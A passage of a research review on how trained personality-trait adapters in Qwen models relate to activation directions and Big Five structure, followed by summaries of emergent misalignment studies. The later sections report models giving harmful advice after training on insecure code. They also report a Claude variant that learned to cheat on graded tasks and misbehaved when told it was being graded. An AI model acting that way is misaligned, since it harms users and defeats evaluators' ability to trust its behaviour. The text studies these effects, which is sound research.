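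The weight updates vary along more dimensions than Qwen's trait directions do. Half of their variance is explained by 20 principal components, whereas two components explain 59% of the variance in the 385 activation directions of Geng and colleagues. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, the project's notes on an earlier set of 100 adapters, reports that variance was more concentrated in that set, with four components explaining 53%. The shares published for that set imply a participation ratio of about 10 or 11, still roughly twice the 5.16 for the activation directions. These numbers don't necessarily mean that trained traits are more independent in behaviour, because weight updates may contain changes that hardly affect the residual stream.

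The direction of an individual weight update also depends on the adapter's random starting point. When the project retrained the adapters for 40 of the 134 adjectives from a different random starting point, each new update was almost at right angles to the old one for the same adjective. But the cosines among the new updates closely matched those among the old ones, with a correlation of 0.997. Cosines between weight updates are therefore meaningful only if the adapters had the same starting point.

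### Opposite traits and the common direction

In the 134-adapter set, adapters for adjectives from the same pole of a Big Five trait had an average cosine of 0.24, while those for adjectives from opposite poles averaged −0.08. Opposites thus pointed in slightly opposing directions, unlike in the activation shifts that Hunter and colleagues measured. The training method probably explains part of this difference. In the training pairs for "warm", the warm answer is preferred to the cold one, and the pairs for "cold" reverse that preference, so training pushes the two adapters apart.

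In a second stage of training, each adapter learned to imitate 12,000 transcripts of the model reflecting and talking in character. The updates for opposite poles now had a cosine of 0.12, so they pointed slightly in the same direction. Every second-stage update also had a cosine of about 0.39 with one common direction. That direction accounted for 15% of the update's squared length, compared with 8% in the first stage. This resembles the result of Hunter and colleagues, who also trained by imitation.

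When the project added the common direction to the unmodified model, the share of answers written as a first-person character rose from 0% to 46%. The model wrote lines such as "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now" instead of offering options for a message. Playing a character is therefore what these adapters share most strongly, much like the shared component that role instructions can add to persona vectors. The project had not yet finished a control that repeats the second stage without any trait, so the direction might also come from training on the model's own text.

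*What the adapters do to activations*, another page of the project's notes, reports that an adapter shifted the residual stream about as far as a written description of the same trait did. The cosine between an adapter's shift and a description's shift averaged 0.60 when the two were for the same trait and 0.34 when they were for different traits. If one common direction accounts for the 0.34 and is equally strong in both kinds of shift, the component along it is about 58% of each shift's length, since 0.58² is 0.34. This is close to the 52% that Hunter and colleagues found in a different model.

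Apart from the common direction, the adapters also used some of the same dimensions as the prompts. The five leading dimensions of the prompt shifts contained 41% of the variance in the adapter shifts, while five random dimensions would contain 0.2%. Adjectives' positions on each weight factor also correlated at 0.81 to 0.92 with their positions on the corresponding activation factor. These results are the best evidence that training and prompting use common trait dimensions, although the same written descriptions served as prompts and as the basis of the training data.

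### What the training text contributes

The training texts may already contain the structure that appears in the weights. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* tested this by using a separate text-embedding model to turn each training answer into a vector that reflects its meaning. For each adjective, it subtracted the average vector of the rejected answers from that of the preferred answers. It then ran the same factor analysis on these differences as on the weight updates.

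The weight updates had an average congruence of 0.750 with the Big Five, compared with 0.731 for the training texts. The cosines between weight updates also correlated at 0.911 with those between text vectors. A repeat with Qwen3-4B gave an average congruence of 0.742. Because the weight updates matched the Big Five only slightly better than the training texts did, the factors in the weights are not evidence that the model had personality structure before training.

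They don't rule out such structure either. The embedding model also learned from human text, so it may associate the same traits as the model being trained. A stronger test would use training texts without the usual associations, such as answers that are warm and careless as often as warm and careful. If a model that learned warmth from these texts still became more careful, the association would have to come from the model.

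The project's evidence is weakest on behaviour, as its page *Behaviour* acknowledges. The page also corrects the reported doses, which were half as large as the project had thought. Subtracting one adapter's worth of the competence factor lowered the judge's score by 3.5 points on a seven-point scale, while adding the same amount raised it by only 0.7, probably because the model already scored close to the top. Subtracting a factor always reduced both conscientiousness and intellect, which looks more like drift or general damage than an effect of one trait on another.

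The effects of combined traits were less additive than *Persona Cartography* reports. In ten mixtures of the Big Five, the median deviation from an additive prediction was 53% of the prediction, about 2.5 times what noise in the judge's scores would produce. The two projects used different models and may have applied different standards when calling effects approximately additive. Ceilings on the judge's scale would also produce deviations, even if the effects inside the model added up exactly.

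### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example of broad spillover. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions; for example, it advised a bored user to try expired medicines. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before this training. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

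Training on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The effect therefore depends on what the code implies about the assistant's intentions. This fits the persona selection model, in which training on unrequested insecure code makes a malicious character more likely. Emergent misalignment also appeared in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, when the researchers formatted their questions as code, so it does not require assistant training.

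The earlier 100-adapter project hints that ordinary traits such as carelessness could be related to malice. The first principal component of its weight updates ran from steady, careful and helpful to unintelligent, sloppy and careless. Pushing Qwen2.5-3B towards the undesirable end made up to 12.5% of its answers misaligned but still coherent. A control direction with a similar composition produced no such answers at the same strengths, and neither did the second and third components. However, pushing the model towards extraversion gave similar misalignment scores with answers that sounded manic rather than harmful, so the scores partly measure style.

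If emergent misalignment comes from one shared direction, models trained on different harmful data should have similar activation shifts. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported this, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between misalignment directions from different training sets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found similar values only when the training sets had similar formats.

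| Training sets | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |

The third row is especially informative because only the format differs. By contrast, training on odd tastes in music gave nearly the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice when both were written as conversations. Part of the agreement that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore come from format. When Li and colleagues removed the direction for insecure code from the model that had learned bad medical advice, its misalignment increased, whereas removing that model's own direction reduced its misalignment.

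*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for shared dimensions. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf reduced these differences to four dimensions for each of four subject areas, including code and sports. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random subspaces would overlap by less than 0.001.

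Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout training on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace's content to a model without harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. A few dimensions that exist before training can therefore produce the broad misalignment, and removing them during training can prevent it.

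Removing the shared component also stopped the model from learning the harmful behaviour in its training data, so the experiment does not show that the narrow trait stays intact without that component. Preventing the model from learning anything harmful would prevent spillover too. Nadaf tested only one model, which was already post-trained, so the subspace could come from either pretraining or post-training.

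### Training that changes behaviour narrowly

Good behaviour can also spread broadly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small amount of reinforcement learning for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for wellbeing. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including those for deception and sycophancy. Training only on health conversations also reduced cheating on unrelated tasks.

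But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of its model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude is a commercial assistant, whereas most studies of spillover train smaller models on small, artificial datasets and test them with short questions.

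Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 Anthropic experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on faulty automatically graded tasks that encouraged cheating. The model learned to cheat on other graded tasks too. On ordinary requests it behaved no worse than the normal version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It did misbehave on such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and let it see the grader, so the new behaviour was broad across topics but depended on the setting.

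Emergent misalignment also depends on how closely a test question resembles the training data. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when their questions were formatted like the training data. Li and colleagues measured resemblance as the distance, in the original model's activation space, between a test question and the average training prompt. After training, models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlations were calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so the relation for individual questions is probably weaker. When Li and colleagues instead instructed models to be evil, distance had no such effect.

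Steering usually applies the same change in every context, but training can teach a model to express a trait more strongly in some contexts than in others. If training strengthened a trait only in graded tasks, traits with overlapping directions would also change in those tasks but not in ordinary conversation. A spillover matrix averaged over one kind of question would miss this difference.
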